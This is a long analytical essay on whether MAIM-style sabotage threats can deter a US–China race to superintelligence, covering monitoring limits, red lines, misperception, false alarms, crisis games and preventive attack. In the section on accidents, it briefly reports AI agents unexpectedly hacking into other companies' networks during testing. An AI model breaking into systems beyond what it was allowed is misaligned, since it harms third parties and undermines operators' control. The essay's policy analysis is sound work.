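Before most of these figures appeared, Jason Ross Arnold made the political case against relying on such observation in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold considers MAIM a valuable starting point, but thinks both countries are likely to misjudge each other's progress.

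Hardware is relatively easy to monitor. Satellites can photograph a datacentre while it is still being built, its demand for electricity shows roughly how much computing it can do, and chip purchases can be traced through suppliers. Arnold agrees that governments should watch all this, but doubts that it reveals how close a rival is to superintelligence. Photographs can't show new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning more from less data, which could matter just as much as hardware.

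Observers can therefore make two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips to offer cloud computing nationwide, wrongly conclude that China was making rapid progress in AI, and attack a harmless project. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and fail to stop a dangerous project before it was finished.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. R1 cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. But the surprise proves less than Arnold suggests. R1 brought a trailing company close to the frontier, which is much less alarming than a leader pulling away, and DeepSeek published the model itself. A recursion with thousands of AI researchers would also need many chips, however good its algorithms, so rivals could at least use hardware to identify projects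 too small to worry about.

It is less useful for choosing among the large ones. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, in addition to those in allied countries. One developer could also spread a training run over several linked datacentres, so that no single building looked big enough for it.

Spies could fill some of the gaps, though probably not equally well for both sides. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories are badly protected and an open society is easier to infiltrate. For now this suits MAIM fairly well, since the United States is ahead and China has the greater need to see what its rival is doing. But the United States would find it harder to confirm that China was holding back, and governments tend to assume the worst when they can't see what a rival is doing.

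Rivals can also learn from published models. Many Chinese companies release theirs openly, so American researchers can study them in detail. But a released model only shows where a laboratory was some time ago. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR's analysis of Anthropic included three internal models better than any the public had seen. A rival that judged Anthropic by its products would have had information that was months out of date.

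States also have a reason to mislead each other. During the Cold War, Khrushchev exaggerated the number of his missiles to look dangerous. Under MAIM, a state that looks dangerous risks sabotage, so Arnold expects states to understate their progress, perhaps using AI-designed propaganda.

He also worries that a spy who can tell how advanced a project is can probably steal its secrets. METR ran into a similar problem with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a sensible reason to keep them private,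 but outsiders then have to rely on METR's judgement.

Still, Beijing now knows a good deal more than Arnold might have expected, because anyone can read Anthropic's filing and METR's conclusions. But this openness depends on private companies wanting investors and public trust, and a government that took over the most advanced project could end it immediately.

Better information might not settle the matter. CSET found that experts with different assumptions about how AI research works can look at the same data and disagree about whether progress will accelerate or level off. An extreme acceleration may therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Even if China's spies obtained all the data, its leaders' analysts might disagree about what it meant.

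### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be precise. They point to the vague American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, and to the law, which constrains people with words like "reasonable". Tax law is one of the few areas of law that tries to specify everything, and they consider it particularly fragile. States could start with a deliberately ambiguous line and clarify it by talking or, if that fails, by mild sabotage.

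Ambiguity does help deter salami slicing. Suppose a state knows only that its rival will attack once AI does some share of its research between 50 and 100 percent. Moving from 50 to 55 percent carries a 10 percent chance of provoking an attack. If the state reaches 90 without being attacked, moving to 95 carries a 50 percent chance. A published limit of 90 percent would let the state go to 89 without risking an attack.

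But this works only if the state believes its rival is watching. A state that reaches 90 percent without any response might conclude that nobody has noticed, or that the threat was a bluff. Each step that drew no response would then make the next one seem less dangerous.

The comparisons with cyberattacks and the law are also weaker than they look. Everyone notices a blackout, even if nobody knew exactly where the red line was. Similarly, under the American policy on Taiwan that Abecassis describes, the United States is vague about how it would respond to an invasion but would easily recognise one. With AI, rivals may not know whether anything has happened. And "reasonable" works in law largely because a court can decide afterwards what it meant, whereas two nuclear powers have no court that both would obey.

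Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that talks would help. A red line can be useful without being numerically precise. American and Chinese officials could agree, for instance, to treat ordinary coding assistants as acceptable and a sealed datacentre where AIs train their successors without human approval as unacceptable. Much in between would still be disputed, but the agreement would prevent some of the worst misunderstandings.

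### Months or days

The time a recursion would leave rivals to respond has been disputed since MAIM first appeared. Hendrycks wrote in 2025 that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. Abecassis answered that it might go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They added that if a red line at recursion proved too late, better transparency would let states enforce earlier ones. Rivals might have to cooperate to get that transparency.

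Even if a recursion takes months, a rival may have too little time to stop it. The rival might need two months to notice the recursion and one month to decide what to do. If it then tried covert sabotage, an open cyberattack and a missile strike in turn, allowing a month each time to see whether the attack had worked, the whole process would take six months. The rival would have time for all three if the recursion took a year. If it took three months, the superintelligence would be finished just as the covert sabotage began. A state that expected this would have to skip the milder attacks, which are the ones it would be most willing to try.

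So far, the evidence from 2026 fits a timescale of months better than one of days. People and scarce chips still limit the pace at Anthropic, and progress there has doubled rather than exploded. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it accelerating further, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Some of the months that Hendrycks and Khoja are counting on may pass before research is fully autonomous, while governments are still arguing about whether anyone has crossed the line.

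A speed limit inside the companies would also give rivals more time. Anthropic now makes any new model that advances the frontier wait 14 days before it works on future models, except for safety research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his November essay, asked Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Over four generations of models, a 14-day wait adds 56 days to a recursion, and a 90-day wait adds almost a year. A fixed wait is also easier to explain than "fully autonomous". But rivals would have to trust the company to obey the rule, because nobody outside can see when a model starts to work on its successor.

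## How misperception could break the standoff

A government that can't see into a rival's laboratories has to act on guesses, and a wrong guess can start a conflict that neither side wants.

### Four kinds of mistake

A state can misjudge its rival's capability. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had. Saddam Hussein had been vague about them, partly to keep Iran afraid of him. A government that exaggerates its progress in AI to impress voters or deter one enemy could alarm another in the same way. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI will make miscalculation more likely.

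A state can also judge a rival's capability correctly but misread its intent. Chinese spies might count every chip an American company owns without learning whether the company wants to sell software or help Washington dominate the world. The company's plans may even depend on what it thinks China is doing. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), the policy researcher David Frelinger says the AGI contest is all about expectations for the future, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding and "self-induced fears".

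Accidents can also look like attacks. When the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, many Americans blamed Spain, and by the end of April the two countries were at war. A US Navy study in 1976 concluded that a fire in a coal bunker had probably set off the ship's ammunition. Accidents are common in AI development. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Engineers who expect sabotage could easily mistake failures like these for attacks.

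An AI accident can even be a cyberattack, as when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that its software also unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine testing. If American agents escaped and broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would see an intrusion coming from American computers, and the true explanation, that nobody had ordered it, would sound like a poor excuse.

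Finally, a state can misjudge its rival's resolve. In October 1950 China warned, through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that it would fight if American troops crossed into North Korea. Washington thought this was a bluff, and within weeks its soldiers were fighting the Chinese army. The United States could make the same mistake about a Chinese warning over a datacentre. China could also misjudge American resolve and sabotage the datacentre, believing the United States wouldn't dare to retaliate.

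Some mistakes make war less likely. A state that overestimates its rival's willingness to sabotage will be more careful than it needs to be, which is good for deterrence. The dangerous mistakes are believing that a harmless project is dangerous, or that a rival's real threat to sabotage is a bluff.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. In 1978 another political scientist, Robert Jervis, explained that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state can build a fortress without frightening its neighbours much, because a fortress can't be used to invade them. Tanks are more alarming because they can be used either to defend a border or to cross it.

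The purpose of an AI project is at least as hard to judge as that of a tank, which can be used for defence or attack. A company that buys more chips, guards its datacentres and keeps its best models secret may be protecting itself from thieves, or it may be preparing an intelligence recursion. Even research on controlling AI is ambiguous, because a state that can control a powerful AI can also use it against its rivals. Under MAIM, a purely defensive step such as burying a datacentre is especially alarming, because it takes away rivals' means of stopping the project.

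In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of how conflicts start. In the deterrence model, an aggressor tests a state that wants to keep things as they are, and any concession encourages the aggressor to demand more. The standard example is Munich in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and takes more precautions in response. Its proponents usually cite the years before the First World War.

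Each model fits some conflicts, but they recommend opposite policies, because a threat that should restrain an aggressor makes a frightened state more frightened. Some made-up numbers show how one threat could do both.

Suppose sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping a project, and a state whose project is stopped loses 20. An ambitious rival would gain 100 from finishing. It knows that nobody will harm it if it holds back, so it values holding back at 0. A frightened rival doesn't want to dominate anyone, and thinks even a successful project would be worth −10 because of the expense and danger. It also values holding back at 0 when it feels safe. But it takes the threat of sabotage as proof that the other state wants to keep it weak and exploit it later, so the value of holding back falls to −50.

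| | Ambitious rival | Frightened rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of racing without the threat** | 100 | −10 |
| **Value of holding back without the threat** | 0 | 0 |
| **Choice without the threat** | Races | Holds back |
| **Value of racing under the threat** | −8 | −19 |
| **Value of holding back under the threat** | 0 | −50 |
| **Choice under the threat** | Holds back | Races |

The threat deters the ambitious rival but leads the frightened one to start a race it never wanted. The threat would deter both if the frightened rival could be confident that it would lose less than 19 by holding back.

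A government seldom knows which kind of rival it has, and Jervis noticed that governments tend to judge this badly. A government knows that its own intentions are peaceful and assumes that its rival knows this too, so if the rival then arms itself, the government concludes that the rival must be planning something hostile. Governments also tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. An American official may know that Anthropic and the Pentagon have spent much of 2026 fighting each other in court, while a Chinese official sees a single, coordinated American AI programme.

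RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes each side's view of the other's intentions as extremely negative, but both models predict this, so it doesn't settle which one fits. Swaine's *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence for a spiral. In a closed-door crisis simulation that Swaine helped to organise, the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation can't show how often real governments misread each other like this. Nor can it show that either government is harmless, since a state can be both frightened and ambitious.

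Doubt alone may keep a race going. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a game-theoretic model in which restraint can fail, even when it is the better outcome, because one rival doubts that the other will make its actions verifiable.

### How many alarms would be false

If real bids for dominance are rare, even good intelligence will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of suspicious AI projects are real bids, and an intelligence agency flags 90 percent of real bids and 10 percent of harmless projects. About two-thirds of the projects it flags would be harmless.

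Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, 50 are real bids and 950 are harmless. The agency flags 45 of the real bids and 95 of the harmless projects, which makes 140 alarms. The chance that any one alarm is true is therefore

45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

About two in three of the agency's alarms concern harmless projects, but an official who hears that the agency catches 90 percent of real bids might well assume that an alarm is 90 percent likely to be true.

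The result depends heavily on the 5 percent share of real bids. Several American companies openly want to build superintelligence, so a nervous Chinese analyst might put the share at 30 percent, and then 79 percent of alarms would be true. If the share is 5 percent and a second, independent investigation of equal quality confirms an alarm, the chance that the alarm is true rises from 32 to 81 percent. But the second investigation takes time, and a state that always waits for confirmation will miss 19 percent of real bids instead of 10 percent.

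Under the earlier rule for when to attack, a missile strike made sense only if the danger from the project was above 40 percent, and covert sabotage, with its 1 percent chance of war, made sense above 2 percent. Even if every real bid would end in disaster, a single alarm isn't enough to justify the strike. The original 5 percent is already enough to justify covert sabotage, so a state that followed the rule would sabotage every suspicious project without waiting for an alarm.

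That would be a terrible policy. If the state sabotaged 20 such projects and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 18 percent. On average, only one of the projects would have been a real bid. The rule is flawed partly because it leaves out the harm to the owners of harmless projects, who would also learn that holding back doesn't protect them.

### More than one rival

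MAIM allows every state to act for itself, so a harmless project has to look harmless to all of them. If three rivals watch it independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If any one state's alarm leads to an attack, the most easily alarmed state would in effect decide for everyone. Only about 16 percent of the projects attacked would then be real bids, compared with 32 percent when only one state was watching.

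Having several rivals makes MAIM more dangerous to a careful state, but it also strengthens deterrence against a reckless state making a real bid. In the first example of a determined state, rivals needed an 83 percent chance of stopping the project. That looked out of reach for one saboteur, but three saboteurs, each with an independent 45 percent chance of success, would just reach it.

Fewer false attacks would occur if nobody attacked until two of the three watchers had raised an alarm. Only about 3 percent of harmless projects would then be at risk, and the watchers would still catch 97 percent of real bids. But rivals would have to share their intelligence and agree to wait for each other, and their assessments would have to be independent. Three agencies that had all read the same leaked memo could make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

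The victim of an attack may also blame the wrong state. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers, and officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel.

When there are several rivals, attribution matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. If Russia sabotaged an American project and left evidence that pointed to China, the United States might retaliate against the wrong country. Cold War strategists also worried that a third power could set off a war between two others, which they called a "catalytic" war.

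RAND found that players in its exercises were slow to identify attackers. It ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, in which the players acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China stirred up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack in time to respond, according to *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on these "Societal Warfare" games. Because China was responsible in the scenario, the games don't measure how often players would blame an innocent country.

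### What crisis games can show

Nobody has ever attacked a rival's project to prevent a superintelligence, so much of the evidence on how governments might behave comes from games.

The game closest to MAIM is Breakwater, which RAND designed to study when competitors in an AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. It is also meant to show how players' beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) presents only "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays. At this stage, Breakwater can help identify what might go wrong, but it does not estimate how likely an attack is.

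*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players discussed an imaginary national security crisis. Although they all faced the same crisis, players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. If Chinese and American officials also disagree about that advantage, each side could misjudge how the other will react, even when both have perfect information about the technology.

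In October 2025 the crisis simulation group at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, helped to organise a public panel in Washington on how the AI race might shape a crisis between the United States and China. Experts on China and on crisis simulation discussed plausible scenarios, including ones in which AI made a conflict less dangerous. Because the panel was a discussion and not an experiment, it is evidence only of what well-informed people consider possible.

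*How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a journalist's account of taking part in a different Washington game, with political staffers and China specialists as players. The danger in that game was that an AI-enabled defensive system would make a military crisis escalate uncontrollably. Like much of the work on AI and escalation, the account concerns AI in weapons, which can cause a war whether or not anybody is racing towards superintelligence.

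League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that organisers usually run such games only a few times, leave many variables uncontrolled, and attract players who are biased towards action. Attacking a datacentre makes a game more interesting and kills no one. On the other hand, players know they are in an exercise and have been told that something important is about to happen, so they may be more alert to misunderstandings than tired officials on an ordinary day. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* makes the broader criticism that researchers had barely tested the common claims about AI and escalation.

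### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Troops prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. An analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

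The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, had given the chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, and the analyst used AI again to write it up as an intelligence report. More experienced analysts eventually checked the underlying information and caught the error, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

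*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". A Defense Department official would not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, but told The Daily Beast that the department was committed to rigorously verifying its intelligence.

This incident concerns the use of AI in warning and intelligence, not a race to build AI. Nobody was trying to stop a Chinese AI project, so it is not evidence about whether the threat of sabotage would deter one. It does show how far a false alarm can spread before anyone checks it. Once the chatbot's guess appeared in an official report, the people planning the operation could not easily see how weak the evidence was.

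Agencies that watch foreign AI projects will probably use AI as well, because they have so much material to search. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI already puts analysts under pressure to work faster, and one source said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. An error about a datacentre would also be harder to catch than one about a ship's cargo, because a physical inspection wouldn't show whether a project is a bid for dominance.

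Still, the human checks worked, and a boarding might not have led to war. Biddle's claim that the incident could have led to human extinction is exaggerated. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The case also shows that American intelligence could be badly wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo long before chatbots existed, so AI may only have sped up the later mistake.

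### Whether MAIM creates a hair trigger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that MAIM would make misperception much more dangerous. They argue that nobody will know when a rival's project has reached the critical point, so each side will watch the other's AI development with near-paranoia. Mazarr quotes their conclusion that this could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race, not from MAIM. They have a good point about the cause of the fear. If Chinese leaders think an American company is about to build something that could disarm China, they will be afraid with or without MAIM, so abandoning it wouldn't reassure them.

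A comparison with a nuclear false alarm also suggests that "hair-trigger" is too strong a term for now. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to report, and correctly called it a false alarm. A government that suspects a recursion today probably has weeks or months to check. But Petrov's superiors could risk waiting because they had a second-strike capability, whereas a government that fears a rival's superintelligence can't take that risk.

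MAIM could still make the race more dangerous. To sabotage a project on short notice, a state has to prepare, for instance by putting hidden software in a rival's datacentres. If the rival finds the software, it can't easily tell whether the intruder was spying, preparing for an emergency or about to attack. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the "cybersecurity dilemma". Spies would plant some of this software anyway, but a state that adopts MAIM has a reason to plant more and to put it where finding it would cause the most alarm.

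Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is therefore stronger for MAIM as a prediction than as a recommendation. Predicting that states will sabotage each other causes little or none of the sabotage, but a government that follows advice to prepare for sabotage, and to let its rivals know, is partly responsible for how they react.

The RAND argument has a weakness too, because Mazarr also says that the threat to attack AI projects isn't credible. If neither country would dare to attack, it is hard to see how a hair trigger could lead to an attack. Both criticisms can be right if they apply to different kinds of attack. States might be far too cautious to launch missiles at each other's datacentres, but quick to use covert sabotage on weak evidence. The most likely result of a false alarm would then be a wrecked training run and an angry, suspicious owner. The danger would depend on how the owner responds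 and whether it correctly guesses who did it.

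## When deterrence turns into preemptive or preventive attack

Perfect intelligence would prevent false alarms, but it wouldn't prevent every war. Two governments can understand each other completely and still fight.

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer. In 1995 Fearon explained why rational governments might fail to reach one. Sometimes they hide their strength or bluff about their resolve, so neither knows what the other would accept. They can also face a commitment problem, in which a declining state can't rely on its rival's promises and may prefer to fight while it still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the standard example of how commitment problems can lead to war even when both sides have full information.

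### How two well-informed states end up fighting

Suppose two states are dividing a prize, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. One of the states is in decline. If it fights now, it can expect to win a share p of the prize in both years, but it loses c by fighting. If it waits until the balance of power has shifted, it can expect only a smaller share, p′, of next year's prize.

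The rising state would like to avoid a war, and the most it can offer is the whole of this year's prize. Next year it will be stronger, and will leave the declining state only p′, because that is all the declining state could then win by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p′, and the declining state fights if

2p − c > 1 + p′

Let p be 0.6, c be 0.1 and p′ be 0.02. For the declining state, fighting is worth 1.10 and peace is worth 1.02, so it attacks, even though neither state has made a mistake. The rising state would willingly promise a tenth of next year's prize, which would be just enough to keep the peace, but both states know that nothing will force it to keep that promise next year.

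The result changes if the shift is uncertain, or smaller, or longer-lasting.

| What the declining state expects | Value of fighting | Value of peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its share will certainly fall to 0.02** | 1.10 | 1.02 | Fights |
| **Its share has a 50 percent chance of falling to 0.02** | 1.10 | 1.31 | Waits |
| **Its share will certainly fall to 0.3** | 1.10 | 1.30 | Waits |
| **Its share has a 50 percent chance of falling to 0.02, and the change lasts ten years** | 6.50 | 4.10 | Fights |

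In the second row, the expected share next year is 0.31, halfway between 0.6 and 0.02. The state would attack only if it were more than 86 percent sure of the shift. In the third row, the state loses half its share and still prefers peace. Belief in a decisive advantage therefore matters a great deal. Most new weapons change the balance of power somewhat and leave room for a bargain, but a superintelligence that could disarm a nuclear power might leave its rivals with almost nothing.

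Better information can therefore make war more likely. If a spy confirms what a state had thought only 50 percent likely, the state loses the doubt that had kept it from attacking. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly warns that the mere prospect of one side becoming confident of winning could provoke an extreme, possibly nuclear, response from the other.

The last row is the most worrying. If the advantage would last ten years, a state should attack once it thinks the shift is more than about 9 percent likely. Even a weak state that expects to win only 30 percent of the prize will fight if the alternative is ten years of getting almost nothing. In the two-year example, a state that expects to win less than half the prize never fights, because its rival can always offer it enough to prevent an attack.

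Japan was in roughly this position in 1941. The United States had cut off its oil, the Japanese navy had about two years' supply, and many Japanese leaders doubted they could win a long war, but Japan attacked anyway. In the Perry World House and RAND volume, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller uses Japan as an example of "strategic desperation", and thinks Chinese leaders might feel much the same if they expected a decisive defeat in the AI race.

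The example assumes that fighting settles the question permanently, but a state that only delays its rival will face the same choice again. It also assumes that the two states would make a deal if one were available. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that national pride, or the fear of looking unpatriotic, could make leaders very reluctant to trade away any sovereignty, so they might fight even when a bargain was possible.

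The main restraint between nuclear powers is the damage a nuclear war would do. Suppose that damage equals ten times the annual prize. In the first row, a 1 percent chance that an attack leads to nuclear war adds 0.1 to the cost of fighting, so the value of fighting falls to 1.00 and the state prefers peace. This risk will do little to deter a leader who thinks that losing the race would itself mean destruction.

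### When leaders would be most tempted

Burdette and Demelash studied these pressures for RAND in a May 2025 working paper and later in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They describe four variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the list in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. A country that is behind has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, but it would have very little time if a recursion changed the military balance within months.

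Another factor is how well an attack would work. Rivals have obvious targets if developing AGI depends on a few enormous datacentres, but an attack looks much less useful if the work is scattered across many sites.

Leaders also have to consider the harm an attack would bring on their own country, including the victim's retaliation. For the United States and China, the worst consequence would be escalation to a general war, which could cause the destruction the attacker feared.

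Finally, the risk of attack depends partly on whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. That conflict could fall short of war, for example if the rival makes extreme demands once it is strong enough. The United States would presumably not bomb Britain to stop it from building superintelligence, although Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

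According to the study, the risk of war is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. Leaders might then attack, but only if they also believed that force could stop the shift in power without starting a general war. That is a demanding set of beliefs, and Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

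They also found that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, even though the state without AGI is the one in danger. The formula suggests a reason. Suppose a state that already has AGI could win 90 percent of the prize by fighting now, and would still get half of it after its rival caught up. It would attack if the cost were below 0.3. The declining state in the first example, which stood to lose almost everything, would attack only if the cost were below 0.18. A dominant state has a lot to lose from equality, and its AI would probably lower the cost of attacking. It would also know that AGI worked, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

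This finding fits poorly with MAIM, which usually assumes that a country that has fallen behind attacks the leader. It suggests that the leader may be the greater danger. Some American strategists are already considering this possibility. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it might act to halt a Chinese AGI project, and includes strikes on Chinese datacentres among the options. Yet the same report argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make either country dominant, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If that is right, the case for risking a war to stop a rival's project is much weaker.

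In the RAND study, the decision to attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Clark describes a resulting dilemma, in which telling policymakers that AI may transform the world seems responsible, but leaders who are convinced of it are also the most likely to attack. In RAND's exercise on an AGI crisis, some players wanted a more aggressive response because they expected a first-mover advantage, but they would have had to bypass the government's usual procedures to carry it out. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell what AGI could do for its army, though he admits that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it.

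MAIM has the same problem. Its threats are credible only if leaders think a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable, and leaders who think this are also more willing to start a war. Efforts to make the threat of sabotage believable could therefore also make preventive attack attractive.

### Whether the shift would be large enough

Fearon, whose theory explains how shifts in power cause wars, doubts that AI would shift power enough to cause one. In an essay in the Perry World House and RAND volume, he argues that even a state with superintelligence would struggle to escape nuclear retaliation. If he is right, p′ for a nuclear power would stay well above 0.02, at least where its survival was at stake.

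Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about winning. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. By the same logic, an AI that made the American economy several times larger would not let the United States conquer China.

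The AI would have to disarm China instead, and Fearon thinks it could never be confident of succeeding. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that must all go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse the full strike. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could move its missile submarines to Lake Qinghai and the United States could put some in Lake Superior.

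Some people answer that a superintelligence would find a way round any defence. Fearon replies that racing to build one would make no sense if its powers had no limits. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all research on superintelligence immediately, including one's own, because no government could be trusted with the result.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that, in conventional war, militaries using AGI would still face many of the difficulties that make decisive victories rare. It adds that policymakers who accepted this would have less reason for secrecy and haste.

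Fearon makes a good case that a disarming strike would be reckless, but his countermeasures, such as putting missile submarines in lakes, take time. If AI progressed fast enough, a nuclear power could be vulnerable for months between its old defences failing and its new ones being ready. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike would be unlikely even then. He worries more about a crisis in which two governments each fear that the other will strike first.

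Leaders who don't share Fearon's doubts might still want to attack, but Mueller doesn't assume that China's leaders would. They might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. An attack would interfere with that plan. He also notes that leaders who go to war are usually unwilling to knowingly take large risks.

The United States could try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest ask how it could convince China that it would not engage in "trampling," their word for an American attempt to threaten another country's survival with overwhelming AI.

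They see two obstacles. First, a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may not restrain it later. If AI brought enormous economic growth, a sum that now looks ruinous could become trivial. Second, what the government wants may change. Trump's successor will take office in January 2029 and may have different goals, and even the same leaders could become more aggressive once they had the power to dominate.

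The United States would therefore find it very difficult to reassure China completely, but it may not have to. Before attacking, China would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to trample China. If Chinese leaders thought each of these was 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the overall chance would be about 34 percent. At 40 percent each, it would be about 6 percent, below the 9 percent at which the state in the ten-year example attacked. The United States could thus prevent a war by making China somewhat less suspicious, even if China still didn't trust it.

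### Strikes on nuclear programmes

No government has yet attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from becoming too powerful. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, and one case in which an attack was considered but not carried out.

In the early 1960s, American satellites and spy planes photographed the sites where China was developing a nuclear bomb. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Officials in Washington went on studying air strikes and sabotage, but according to a State Department analysis, a small Chinese arsenal would change the military balance very little, and an attack might only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

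China tested a bomb the following month. American intelligence had predicted in August that the test would probably come after the end of the year. Analysts had also expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. Although Mao had frightened many people by talking casually about nuclear war, China kept its arsenal small for decades, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that France had supplied and international inspectors were visiting. Israel knew that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but experts still disagree about how useful the reactor would have been for making them. The raid destroyed it in a couple of minutes, before it had begun operating, and Israel lost no aircraft.

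Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a bomb without a well-organised effort to build one. Afterwards, Saddam started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which grew from a few hundred people to several thousand. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded that the raid had increased Saddam's determination. Foreign governments discovered the full extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Defenders of the raid say that without it, Iraq might have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait. That is possible, but ending the programme still took a war and years of inspections.

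Iran's programme was much more advanced when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. Inspectors knew that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran wasn't building a weapon. On 22 June American bombers hit three sites, including an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

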